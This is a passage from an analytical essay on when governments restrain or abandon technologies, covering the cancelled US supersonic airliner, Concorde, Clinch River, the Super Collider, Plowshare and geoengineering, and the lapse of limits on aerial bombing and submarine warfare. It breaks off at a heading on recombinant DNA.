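| 17 December 1969 | Senate, to delete the funds | Failed, 22 to 58 |
| 27 May 1970 | House, to delete the funds | Failed, 86 to 102 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate, to delete the funds | Passed, 52 to 41 |
| 18 March 1971 | House, to delete the funds | Passed, 217 to 203, then 215 to 204 on a second vote |
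| 24 March 1971 | Senate, to restore the funds | Failed, 46 to 51 |
| 12 May 1971 | House, to revive the project | Passed, 201 to 195 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate, to reject the revival | Passed, 58 to 37 |

After the Senate vote in December 1970, the two chambers compromised by funding the project only until the end of March, so they had to decide again. Bell thinks a change in procedure also mattered. In May 1970 the House had counted votes on the cut without recording names. By March 1971 it was recording how each member voted on an amendment, so members could no longer support the airliner while appearing neutral to their constituents.

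In May the government asked for $85 million to close the project down, but the House voted 201 to 195 to spend the money on continuing it, according to LCV's *SST II* (1971), an environmental group's record of the vote. The Senate rejected continued funding a week later. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, which cites the Congressional Record, gives the Senate count as 58 to 37, though some accounts give 58 to 39.

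The Senate then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the project, as The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported. Senators approved $155.8 million, which the House cut to $97.3 million, according to The Press' *S.S.T. MOVE* (1971). Compensation reduced the losses of the companies that had most reason to oppose cancellation.

The budget process also helped the opponents. They would have needed a majority in both chambers to ban a product, but they could stop the airliner with a majority in one, because the project needed both chambers to approve new money every year. In May the Senate ended the project, although the House wanted to revive it.

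### Was it a good investment?

Treasury Secretary John Connally told senators in March 1971 that the airliner could improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over twenty years. Supporters also said that royalties would repay the government after 300 sales and earn it another $1 billion after 500.

Even those royalties would not have been impressive. Suppose the government invested $1 billion in 1970 and received $2 billion in 1985, after selling all 500 aircraft. Discounted at 5 percent a year, $2 billion in fifteen years is worth

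$2 billion ÷ 1.05^15 ≈ $960 million.

The government would have roughly broken even if everything had gone well.

Many economists doubted that the airliner would succeed. Its opponents persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against it. Some economists pointed out that the airliner's trade forecasts left out what Americans would spend abroad after flying there on it. Paul Samuelson told senators that Concorde was a lemon and that the American aircraft was also a poor long-term investment.

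But doubts about the airliner's economics were not new. *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the scientists' part in the debate, notes that Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had itself concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST [supersonic transport] program". Congress funded the project for years after that warning. Poor economics probably made the airliner easier to cancel, but they don't explain why Congress cancelled it when it did.

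### Advice the White House withheld

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the project soon after taking office in 1969. In the first, a committee of senior officials divided the work among several panels. The economics panel doubted that the airliner could compete with subsonic jets. The environment panel concluded that a very high percentage of people who heard the sonic boom would find it intolerable.

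James Beggs, the transport official who summarized the panels' work, made it sound much more favourable than it was. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, and the economist Hendrik Houthakker protested in writing. The physicist Richard Garwin led the second review, which advised the government to end the contracts and stop funding the prototypes. Nixon announced in September 1969 that the project would continue.

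The White House tried to keep both reviews secret. Representative Henry Reuss forced it to release the first in October 1969, but Garwin's report stayed confidential until August 1971, after Congress had cancelled the airliner. DuBridge, who had advised against the project, now defended it. He told a congressman that he was a soldier and that the President had made up his mind.

Senators could read the first review by December 1969, but they still voted 58 to 22 to keep funding the airliner. Releasing Garwin's report might have had more effect because its advice was blunter, but much of its substance became public anyway. In May 1970 he testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee at hearings held by Senator William Proxmire, the airliner's main opponent in the Senate. Garwin told the committee that each time Boeing missed a target, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued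 new specifications for a less desirable aircraft.

### Noise and the upper atmosphere

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang. They hear it along the whole supersonic part of the route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the FAA arranged eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months. Afterwards 73 percent of the residents polled said they could learn to live with booms of that strength, but more than 15,000 people had complained.

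Those booms averaged 1.3 pounds of extra pressure per square foot. Kennedy's proposal had set limits of 1.5 pounds when cruising and 2 when accelerating. But engineers made the aircraft heavier to improve its economics, and a heavier aircraft makes a stronger boom. The final design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and its expected boom was 2 pounds when cruising and 3.5 when accelerating.

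The engines' noise was also a problem near airports. Garwin said that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. He was comparing 125 decibels with 108. Each 10-decibel increase means ten times as much sound power, so a 17-decibel difference means 10^1.7, or about fifty, times as much. His comparison is correct but slightly misleading, because people usually hear a 10-decibel increase as a doubling of loudness. To someone beside the runway, the airliner would still have seemed about three times as loud as one jumbo jet.

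The risk to the upper atmosphere was much harder to assess. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, told the Joint Economic Committee in May 1970 that 500 supersonic aircraft could greatly increase the water vapour at the height where they flew, which might warm the surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. According to an aide to Proxmire, his testimony made people take seriously a risk that others had dismissed as a scare story.

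Train may have identified the wrong chemical. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust threatened ozone more than water vapour did, and *The Supersonic Transport* later concluded that water vapour might matter less than scientists had thought. Congress was therefore acting on uncertain evidence, as Collingridge would have expected at such an early stage.

Supporters replied that two prototypes could do no harm and would help to settle the question. Bell doubts that a test programme of 100 flying hours could have settled it. The feared effect depended on hundreds of aircraft flying for years, so a small trial would have provided little evidence about it.

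The economic and environmental objections were also connected. To calm fears about the sonic boom, the Nixon administration promised in 1969 that the airliner would not fly supersonically over the United States. But the FAA had based many of its sales forecasts on overland flights. Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate, later told Bell that the economics had deteriorated once supporters made concessions to environmentalists. Restricting the airliner's use lowered its expected value, which made it easier to cancel.

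### Why Congress changed its mind in 1970

The weak business case and the boom were both familiar by 1969, so something else must explain why the Senate reversed itself within a year. One likely cause is that the administration wanted $290 million, after Congress had provided $85 million for the previous year. Inflation, the Vietnam War and domestic programmes were already straining the budget. The environmental movement was also growing fast. The first Earth Day took place in April 1970, and campaigners made the airliner an issue in that autumn's elections.

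Both sides lobbied intensely. Unions and manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements supporting the airliner, and Washington State's two senators chaired powerful committees and could trade favours for votes. Among the opponents was William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, who ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, with about 4,000 members, from his home in the evenings. A wealthy schoolteacher helped fund a wider coalition of opponents. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the contracts each state might win, the coalition responded with a map showing that most states would pay more in taxes than they received.

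Olson's theory predicts that the industry would win such a contest, because a few companies had a lot at stake and the cost was spread over millions of taxpayers. An aide to Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington gave a plausible explanation for why it lost. Trading favours works when few voters are watching, he said, but by late 1970 the airliner had become a national issue. The companies also had less of their own money at risk than usual, since the government was paying 90 percent.

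In early 1974, Bell sent questionnaires to 395 current and former senators and representatives to find out what had persuaded them. He received 134 replies, of which 114 were detailed enough to use, or 29 percent of the number he had sent. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental opposition could have stopped the airliner alone. Members on both sides often credited environmentalists with the defeat, but those who had switched from support to opposition more often gave cost or other spending priorities as their own reason.

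These two findings are compatible. Environmental campaigners probably made the airliner controversial, and its cost then gave undecided members of Congress a respectable reason to vote against it. Bell's evidence is limited, though, because members were recalling their motives three years later and most of those he approached sent him nothing useful. *The Supersonic Transport* uses different evidence to reach a similar conclusion, that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities.

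Several of the members who switched also told Bell, or had said publicly at the time, that they liked the aircraft and hoped someone would build it later. They were postponing the airliner rather than rejecting supersonic travel.

### Would more money and more jobs have saved it?

American Heritage argues that the airliner might have survived if the project had been further along, with more money sunk in it and more jobs at stake. The votes were close enough to make this possible. If three senators and seven representatives had changed sides in March 1971, the funding would have continued.

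Past spending did influence some members of Congress. Representative William Whitehurst of Virginia thought it foolish to stop when the government had gone four-fifths of the way. But only six of the useful replies Bell received came from people who had switched to supporting the airliner. Samuelson had already objected that if $800 million wasted was a reason to continue, $1.8 billion wasted would be a stronger reason.

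Bell's lists of members of Congress who changed sides allow a rough test of whether money already spent protected the airliner. In the House, 32 members moved against it and 31 moved towards it. In the Senate, 19 moved against it and one moved towards it. The government had spent more by the end of 1970 than a year earlier, yet the airliner had lost its majority in the Senate. If the money already spent was protecting the project, other influences were stronger.

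The argument about jobs is more convincing. Supporters said the airliner would create 150,000 jobs or more, but nearly all depended on full production. When the Senate voted in December 1970, a Boeing spokesman counted only 4,800 Seattle jobs connected with the airliner. HistoryLink puts the eventual layoffs at 7,500. Few people yet earned their living from the project, and the thousands who might have been hired later didn't know it.

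The armed forces had no stake in the airliner either. As defense secretary, Robert McNamara had refused to spend Pentagon money on it because he saw no military use for it. Before the final decision, Nixon telephoned Senator John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, to ask for his vote, according to Time. Cooper later told Bell that he decided to oppose the airliner after learning that the military didn't need it.

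More progress might also have hurt the project. A flying prototype would have let people hear the engines and given airlines better figures for fuel and range. Airlines held options on 74 Concordes while it was being developed, but Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in 1973 after comparing Concorde's running costs with the Boeing 747's. The judgment in American Heritage is therefore plausible if more progress would have brought many more jobs, but doubtful if it would mainly have brought more spending and better information.

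### Why Concorde continued

Britain and France agreed in a 1962 treaty to develop Concorde together, and the treaty had no clause allowing either to withdraw. When a new British government considered cancelling in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages. Mary Goldring, an editor at *The Economist*, told the Joint Economic Committee in 1970 that on cost alone Britain would have left years earlier. She said Britain stayed because of the treaty, the embarrassment of withdrawing and the possible loss of 60,000 jobs.

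Concorde first flew in 1969 but carried no paying passengers until 1976, so its R was zero throughout the period when Britain most wanted to leave the project. Britain stayed because leaving would have meant breaking a treaty with an important ally, whereas the American government could stop its own project by declining to renew a budget. The timing claim doesn't predict that a project would be this hard to leave before it had delivered anything, but Collingridge's account of entrenchment does.

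The comparison also supports the argument about jobs, since Goldring's figure for Britain is more than ten times Boeing's count for Seattle. But the two programmes differed in so many other ways that nobody can tell how much the jobs mattered.

Concorde was a commercial failure. Only the two national airlines bought it, and American Heritage reports that 16 were built and that the two governments absorbed billions of dollars in development costs. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing all 109 people on board, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. Boeing's 747, which was profitable from 1970, was far more successful. The United States gave up much less by cancelling its airliner than supporters had predicted.

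### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In April 1970, while the American supersonic airliner was still in development, the FAA proposed prohibiting civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The rule took effect in 1973, after the airliner had been cancelled.

The ban did affect Concorde. From 1979 to 1980 the American airline Braniff operated Concordes between Washington and Dallas, and its pilots had to stay below the speed of sound. For more than forty years after that, hardly any civil aircraft could have broken the rule. The ban may also have discouraged companies from designing supersonic aircraft for overland routes, though cost was at least as great an obstacle. When Boeing dropped a later supersonic airliner it was developing with government money, a spokesman said ordinary people couldn't have afforded to fly in it.

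In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound over California without an audible boom reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, so if an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. The method depends on the weather and works only at speeds well below Concorde's.

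In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with limits on noise. The order could not remove the ban by itself, because the FAA has to change its regulations through a formal process. The order allowed two years for permanent noise standards, so they are due in June 2027.

A limit based on noise would suit the original complaint better than one based on speed, since people objected to the boom, not the speed. Trump's order therefore partly corrects the ban rather than simply reversing it. But no company was carrying passengers on a new supersonic aircraft when he signed it. The prospect of such an aircraft was enough to bring an order to repeal a ban that had been in force for 52 years.

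## What stopped other costly programmes before they paid off?

Jobs may have helped keep the Concorde programme going years before the aircraft carried a passenger. If this is common, contracts can make a technology hard to give up long before it works. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied the politics of six American programmes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor, synthetic fuels from coal, and solar cells. Cohen, who led the study with Noll, told Michaud in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine* that she considered four of the six failures. The exceptions were the satellites, which paid off handsomely, and solar cells, which she called a technical success.

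### Jobs come before results

The economists combined a history of each programme with statistical studies of votes in Congress. In *The Federal Photovoltaics Commercialization Program*, Pegram (1989) studied votes on solar cells between 1975 and 1980. He compared how members voted with their party and ideology, the savings that solar power might bring to local electricity users, and the programme's spending in their state or district. Ideology predicted votes best. Local savings also mattered, but the effect of local spending was too weak to distinguish from chance. Pegram notes that his co-authors on the book found clearer effects of spending in other programmes.

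Cohen and Noll concluded that the politics of a programme change once work begins. As The American Prospect summarizes their argument, costs and benefits matter most while Congress is deciding whether to start a programme. Once it is running, closing it would destroy existing jobs. Members whose districts receive little of the money don't seem to be swayed by it, so spreading contracts widely helps a programme only if each share is large enough to notice.

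Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, add that a big project with many workers often becomes too politically important to abandon. If its private partners want to leave, Congress tends to take over their share of the cost. This claim about how support changes is probably based more on the histories than on the statistics. Pegram, at least, could not track support for solar cells from year to year, because the votes were about different things.

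If Cohen and Noll are right, workers on a half-built reactor will defend the programme to protect their wages, even while its realized value (R) is still zero. The timing claim would then need correcting, because the easiest time to stop a programme may be before the first large contract.

Solar cells had few such defenders. The government divided the money among many competing research projects. This helped the research but, in Pegram's view, left no lasting group of supporters. Annual spending reached $150 million in 1980 and then averaged less than $50 million under President Reagan. Expected value doesn't explain the rise very well. Early studies, many by advocates, predicted on average about a hundred times as much solar electricity in 2000 as the Energy Department's main 1979 forecast, yet spending was still growing when that forecast appeared. Support fell after oil became cheaper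 and Reagan, who disliked such programmes, took office.

Success can also create opponents. Cohen and Noll describe a $70 million agreement in 1993 between the supercomputer maker Cray Research and two government laboratories. The government shelved it after Cray's American competitors complained to Congress. Cohen and Noll conclude that governments tend to drop worthwhile projects and continue poor ones.

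### Five programmes that ended early

| Programme | Promised payoff | Money spent | Who stopped it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | A bomber that could fly for days without refuelling | $1.04 billion | President Kennedy | A useful aircraft was still a remote prospect |
| Project Plowshare, mid-1970s | Cheap excavation and more natural gas | At least $82 million | The federal government | Cost, environmental concern and lack of support |
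| Clinch River breeder reactor, 1983 | A reactor that makes more fuel than it uses | $1.7 billion | Congress | Cost |
| Superconducting Super Collider, 1993 | Discoveries in particle physics | About $2 billion | Congress | Cost and the budget deficit |
| Harvard's stratospheric experiment, 2024 | Data on how to cool the planet | Far less than the others | The researchers | The lead scientist wanted to do other work |

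All five cases count as restraint, but restraint in the full sense means stopping because of harm to other people. Only the Harvard experiment clearly meets that definition, and Plowshare partly meets it. The other three ended mainly because they no longer looked worth the money.

### The aircraft, the reactor and the collider

Kennedy told Congress in March 1961 that the nuclear aircraft would need at least another $1 billion before its first experimental flight. In fifteen years, engineers had run jet engines on a reactor's heat in ground tests but had not built a prototype aircraft, according to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit for Congress. A crash could have scattered radioactive material, but Kennedy didn't give this as a reason for stopping the programme.

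The real reason was probably that the United States was buying large numbers of long-range missiles, as the same message says elsewhere. Kennedy also cut the B-70, a supersonic bomber, back to a few prototypes because missiles made a fleet of them unnecessary. The nuclear aircraft was cancelled even though it had several major contractors, including General Electric and Lockheed, and the Air Force had paid about half the cost. The armed forces were never sure what they wanted the aircraft for. According to the audit, the programme kept switching between research and urgent weapon development, and the Pentagon took more than two years to make one major decision.

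The Clinch River reactor project in Tennessee lasted much longer after its purpose had gone. Planners in the 1960s expected demand for electricity to grow quickly and uranium to run short, so a reactor that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium fuel looked essential. Cohen told Michaud that neither expectation held by 1975, yet the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. She blames the project's contracts, which went to companies all over the country. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center similarly argues that President Nixon valued the reactor less as a commercial project than as a source of jobs and votes.

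Industry was supposed to pay half of the Clinch River breeder reactor's expected cost of $500 million. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977), Nixon persuaded Congress to fix industry's contribution at $250 million even if the cost rose. By 1977 the estimated cost was $2.2 billion, so industry's share had fallen from 50 percent to about 11 percent. The companies therefore had little reason to stop the project themselves.

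President Carter tried to end the Clinch River project that year. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists his reasons: the spread of nuclear weapons, a reduced need for breeder reactors, and the project's cost and outdated design. Congress refused to end it. In a statement reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, Carter complained that the government still had to spend $15 million a month on it.

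Earlier administrations had more freedom not to spend money that Congress had voted. In the 1960s Congress repeatedly funded a fighter based on the SR-71 spy plane, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to spend the money. He then had the tools for making the aircraft broken up and sold as scrap for seven and a half cents a pound, according to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*. A 1974 law required the White House to spend what Congress appropriated, so Carter needed votes in Congress, where the contracts mattered most.

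Still, the Clinch River reactor lost support as its costs rose. The House voted 227 to 136 against deleting early construction money in 1975 (League of Conservation Voters, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, 1975) and 246 to 162 against closing the project in 1977 (League of Conservation Voters, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor I*, 1977). In 1981 the reactor survived by only 206 to 186 (League of Conservation Voters, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor (1981)*, 1981). The share of votes cast against the reactor rose from 37 to 47 percent between the first vote and the last. The three amendments differed, so the trend is approximate, but if spending had steadily built support, we would expect that share to have fallen.

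Congress ended the Clinch River reactor project in 1983, when its budget office warned that the cost might exceed $4 billion. Workers had cleared some of the site but had not built the reactor, according to Managerial Econ's *How good is the government at "picking" new technologies?* (2011). Carter had tried to stop the project in 1977 because he feared that plutonium fuel would help more countries build bombs. If he had succeeded, Clinch River would have been a fairly good example of a technology restrained because it might harm others, but Congress acted mainly to save money.

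The Superconducting Super Collider was designed to smash protons together in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. In 1987 the Energy Department expected it to cost about $4.4 billion, but by 1993 estimates had passed $10 billion. That June the House voted 280 to 150 to end it. The Senate tried to save it, but in October the House voted again to end it, by 282 to 143. Workers had already dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

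Cost was probably the real reason for cancelling the collider as well as the stated one, but the distribution of contracts may have decided which expensive project survived. The day before the June vote on the collider, the House kept the space station, which was also far over budget, by a single vote. The station provided work in many states. About 25 states had competed to host the collider, but most lost much of their interest when Texas won in 1988. The comparison isn't perfect, since the station also had foreign partners who would have been angry if the United States had cancelled it.

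### Nuclear explosions for peaceful uses

The Atomic Energy Commission hoped that nuclear explosions could dig harbours and canals cheaply and crack open rock that held natural gas. It carried out 27 tests between 1957 and 1973, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. One test, Gasbuggy, increased a gas field's output by a factor of six to eight, but it also made the gas slightly radioactive, which was a problem.

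The economics were poor. The U.S. Department of Energy says about $82 million had been spent on gas by 1974, and reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of the investment (roughly $12 million to $33 million). *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* adds that the programme never showed that large excavations would work or pay. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests also hindered canal digging, because it banned explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border.

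Many people also objected to the danger. In 1973 the commission set off three 33-kiloton devices at once under western Colorado to release gas. In November 1974 the state's voters passed a constitutional amendment banning nuclear explosions without voter approval, by 58 percent to 42, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado 1974 ballot measures*. The federal programme ended in 1975 or 1977, depending on the account.

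NNSS (2023), a publication about the government's Nevada test site, gives both explanations: the country's need for gas did not justify such elaborate methods, and the public did not support them. It is hard to tell whether either alone would have been enough to stop the programme. The Colorado vote was restraint motivated by concern about harm, but the state was turning down something that would probably have lost money.

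### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering is a much better test, because its expected value is enormous and opposition began before anyone had used it. In the most widely studied method, aircraft would release tiny particles in the stratosphere, high above airline routes, to reflect some sunlight back into space. The particles fall out over time, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

AI Impacts values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, presumably based on the damage from warming that it would prevent. If the world economy produced $200 trillion a year by then, that would be 0.5 to 5 percent of output, which is plausible for climate damage but very uncertain. A full estimate would need to subtract any harm from the cooling itself, such as changes in rainfall.

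Harvard's experiment was much smaller. Researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They arranged a first flight in northern Sweden for June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several environmental groups objected. Harvard's advisory committee then recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted the public in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the experiment was over.

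The lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, said that he wanted to pursue other research, but three years of delay and opposition were probably the main reason the project ended. Two kilograms of dust could hardly have hurt anyone, but opponents feared where the research would lead, including side effects in other countries and a weaker effort to cut emissions. AI Impacts similarly argues that, across the whole field, opposition from scientists and environmental groups prevents the experiments needed before any use.

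This is good evidence that a large anticipated value does not guarantee a strong defence. But the trillions would have gone to people all over the world, most of whom had never heard of the experiment, and the researchers would have received almost none of the money. No government was demanding the results, and few jobs depended on them. The restraint also stopped only one team, and in 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

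A company might hope to keep a little of the value for itself. Even 0.1 percent of AI Impacts' range would be $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In October 2025, nineteen months after Harvard gave up, the Israeli-American company Stardust Solutions announced that it had raised $60 million, a record for a company in this field (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025, *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*). SRM360's *For-Profit Startup Secures $60 Million for Climate Cooling Technology* reports that this brought its total to $75 million, more than any other organization working on the technology had received.

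Stardust planned to test its particles inside an aircraft flying in the stratosphere in April 2026. That month it also proposed safety rules for the field, which has few (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). In May it revealed that the particles were made of silica and described its technology in six studies (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). Its chief executive had said that the company would not use the technology until governments authorized it (Meyer, 2025, *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*). Stardust gives up little by promising this while the technology is unfinished, and investors who expect billions will have a reason to press governments for permission.

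A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, already releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". After its founder launched balloons from Mexico without asking permission, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Cynthia Scharf, a climate researcher quoted by DW, worries that unaccountable private funding could far exceed what governments have spent.

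American states have also begun to ban geoengineering pre-emptively. Tennessee did so in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters worried about real proposals, while others believed the conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray chemicals in secret. The bans have probably stopped very little so far, because no company was ready to deploy the technology in any of the three states.

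The laws are also broad enough to cover cloud seeding, an older technique for producing more rain or snow. None of the three states relied on it. Utah and Idaho, which pay for cloud seeding to increase their mountain snow, did not pass such bans in 2025. This fits the timing claim, although dry states would have had reason to protect cloud seeding even if they only hoped to use it.

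## When were limits dropped once a technology proved useful?

Nobody knows whether the state bans on geoengineering would last if the technology worked and companies wanted to sell it. Three older limits applied to technologies that did reach that point. If the timing claim is right, those limits should have held while realized value (R) was close to zero and weakened once R began to rise.

| Limit | Adopted | Evidence of value | Reversal |
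|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons and aircraft | 1899, for five years | Airship trials in 1905; first bombs from an aeroplane in war in 1911 | Lapsed in 1905; most great powers refused to renew it in 1907 |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | 1930, restated in 1936 | Germany's campaign of 1917 | Germany from 1939; the United States in December 1941 |
| Research on recombinant DNA | Moratorium in 1974, guidelines in 1976 | Insulin gene copied in 1978; first drug approved in 1982 | Relaxed in steps from 1978 to 1982 |

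### Bombing from the air

In 1899 Russia asked the governments meeting at The Hague to ban bombing from balloons permanently. Balloons drifted with the wind, and the few attempts to bomb from them had gone badly. When Austria sent small balloons carrying bombs towards Venice in 1849, the wind blew some back over the Austrian lines. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, found no record of anyone even testing the idea in the half-century before the conference.

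Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, proposed that the ban expire. He argued that the delegates had no experience of the weapons they were proposing to ban for ever. He also thought that steerable balloons might hit important targets accurately and so confine the destruction to them. A French general agreed that better balloons might become a "practical and lawful means of waging war". Russia wanted the ban to last at least ten years but accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous. Inventors in France and Germany were already working on steerable airships, so the delegates had good reason to expect improvement. The five-year limit fits Young's finding that uncertain parties prefer agreements that expire or are easy to leave.

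The ban took effect in September 1900 and expired in September 1905. France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Japan joined, according to Overheid.nl's list of parties to the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Britain did not join. Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, had urged it to explore dropping bombs from balloons.

The ban was in legal force for five years and probably stopped nobody. Russia and Japan were both parties to it when they fought each other in 1904 and 1905, but they had only drifting balloons, and the enemy would almost certainly have captured any that crossed the lines.

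By 1907 airships were much better. Royse credits the French army's *Patrie* with carrying 1,000 pounds of bombs to a target 140 miles away. Germany's Zeppelin III could carry 760 pounds for 130 miles, though with that load it could climb to only 1,500 feet, where soldiers on the ground could shoot at it. France had already shown in 1905 trials that bombing from an airship was feasible.

When Belgium proposed renewing the ban at the second Hague conference in 1907, France refused. One of its delegates later said that giving up the weapon would mean giving up a right of national defence. Germany said it would accept a ban if everyone else did, which was a safe offer because France had already declined. Russia had sponsored the original ban, but it now had the third-strongest air programme by Royse's ranking and proposed only regulating what aircraft could bomb.

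Italy proposed banning bombs from unmanned or unsteerable balloons, like those Austria had sent to Venice, but allowing them from steerable airships with military crews. Its delegate, General de Robilant, predicted that the leading countries "will not easily give up the right to use them". Italy voted for Belgium's proposal in committee but never signed the declaration.

By then Britain, which had almost no airships, had come to support a ban. It asked for one lasting until the end of a third peace conference, longer than Belgium had proposed. That conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is still formally in force. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

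When France, Germany and Russia turned against the ban on bombing from the air, no airship or aeroplane had yet dropped a bomb in war, so the realized value of bombing was zero. Armies could already use airships for reconnaissance, but the ban would not have affected that. The expected value of bombing was enough to defeat the ban. Expected value later also led to presidential orders to open the deep seabed to mining and to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The *Patrie* gave little support to these expectations, since a storm tore it from its moorings six weeks after the conference and it disappeared over the Atlantic.

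Still, the governments only had to decline to renew the ban. If Russia had won the permanent ban it sought in 1899, France and Germany would have had to publicly renounce a promise, and they might have hesitated.

An Italian pilot was the first to drop bombs from an aeroplane, attacking Turkish forces in Libya in November 1911. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. In 1923, a commission of lawyers drafted rules that would have banned bombing meant to terrorize civilians or destroy non-military private property, but no government adopted them. At a disarmament conference in the early 1930s, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, and delegates worried that countries could convert airliners to replace them.

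Britain also offered to give up bombing in 1933, but it wanted an exception for policing "outlying regions". Its air force was already bombing rebellious villages in Iraq and elsewhere because this was cheaper than sending troops. Britain insisted on keeping this use while offering to give up the kind of bombing it feared from its neighbours. This is better evidence for the timing claim than the events of 1907. But Britain had earlier defended expanding bullets for colonial wars in a similar way, so the exception may have had more to do with empire than with timing.

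The 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration applies only in wars where every belligerent has joined it, so it did not cover either world war. In 1942 the US War Department still announced that it "will not be observed". The declaration then attracted little attention until Ukraine began attacking Russia with balloons that carry satellite-guided triggers. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the American air force lawyer Ted Richard, recommends that the United States formally withdraw so that it can use such weapons without appearing to break the law. The United States has not used attack balloons in war, so their value to it is still anticipated.

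### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

Governments restricted submarines after seeing what the weapon could do. Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and make sure the people on board were safe before sinking it. In February 1917 Germany told its submarines to sink ships around Britain without warning, and in April they sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. For some months Britain and its allies lost ships faster than they could build them. The campaign also helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

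Britain long suspected that submarines would help its rivals more than itself. In 1804 it hired the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop underwater weapons, and the next year he blew up a brig in a demonstration. Admiral St Vincent thought the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of war that a country in command of the sea did not want. After winning at Trafalgar, Britain lost interest in Fulton. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, it proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused.

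Instead, the naval powers agreed in 1930 that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only in calm weather near land or another vessel. Governments restated the rule in 1936 so that more countries could join, and Germany joined that year.

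A navy that obeyed this rule in a war would lose most of the submarine's value against merchant shipping. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its concealment, which is almost its only protection. The merchant ship can then radio for help, ram the submarine or open fire on it. The submarine also has no room for a captured crew. In peacetime, though, navies gave up nothing by following the rule, which probably explains why governments accepted it even though the submarine had already proved effective.

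The rule broke down once countries had a use for submarines. Italian submarines secretly attacked merchant ships in 1937, during the Spanish Civil War. Germany began the Second World War with orders to follow the rule, although one of its submarines sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war. Germany lifted most of the restrictions within about a year.

The United States reversed its policy within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the navy to begin "Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" against Japan. HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan*, a history of the decision by the naval officer Joel Holwitt, notes that the order overturned a principle as old as the country, that civilian ships may cross the seas without interference. Naval planners had been considering the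 change for months.

When the American navy dropped its limits on submarine warfare, its submarines had not yet sunk a Japanese merchant ship, and their torpedoes often failed until 1943. By the end of the war, the submarines had sunk more than 1,100 merchant ships. The navy therefore acted on expected value, but it based its forecast on Germany's results in two wars, which made the forecast far more reliable than the hopes for airships in 1907.

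The outbreak of war changed governments' priorities between 1936 and 1941. Navies already knew what submarines could do, but sinking merchant ships suddenly became very valuable, and governments cared much less about harm to an enemy's sailors. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether realized value is harder to give up than anticipated value. The rule's years in force are also little evidence that it restrained navies, because for most of the 1930s the naval powers had no wish to do what it forbade.

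### Recombinant DNA

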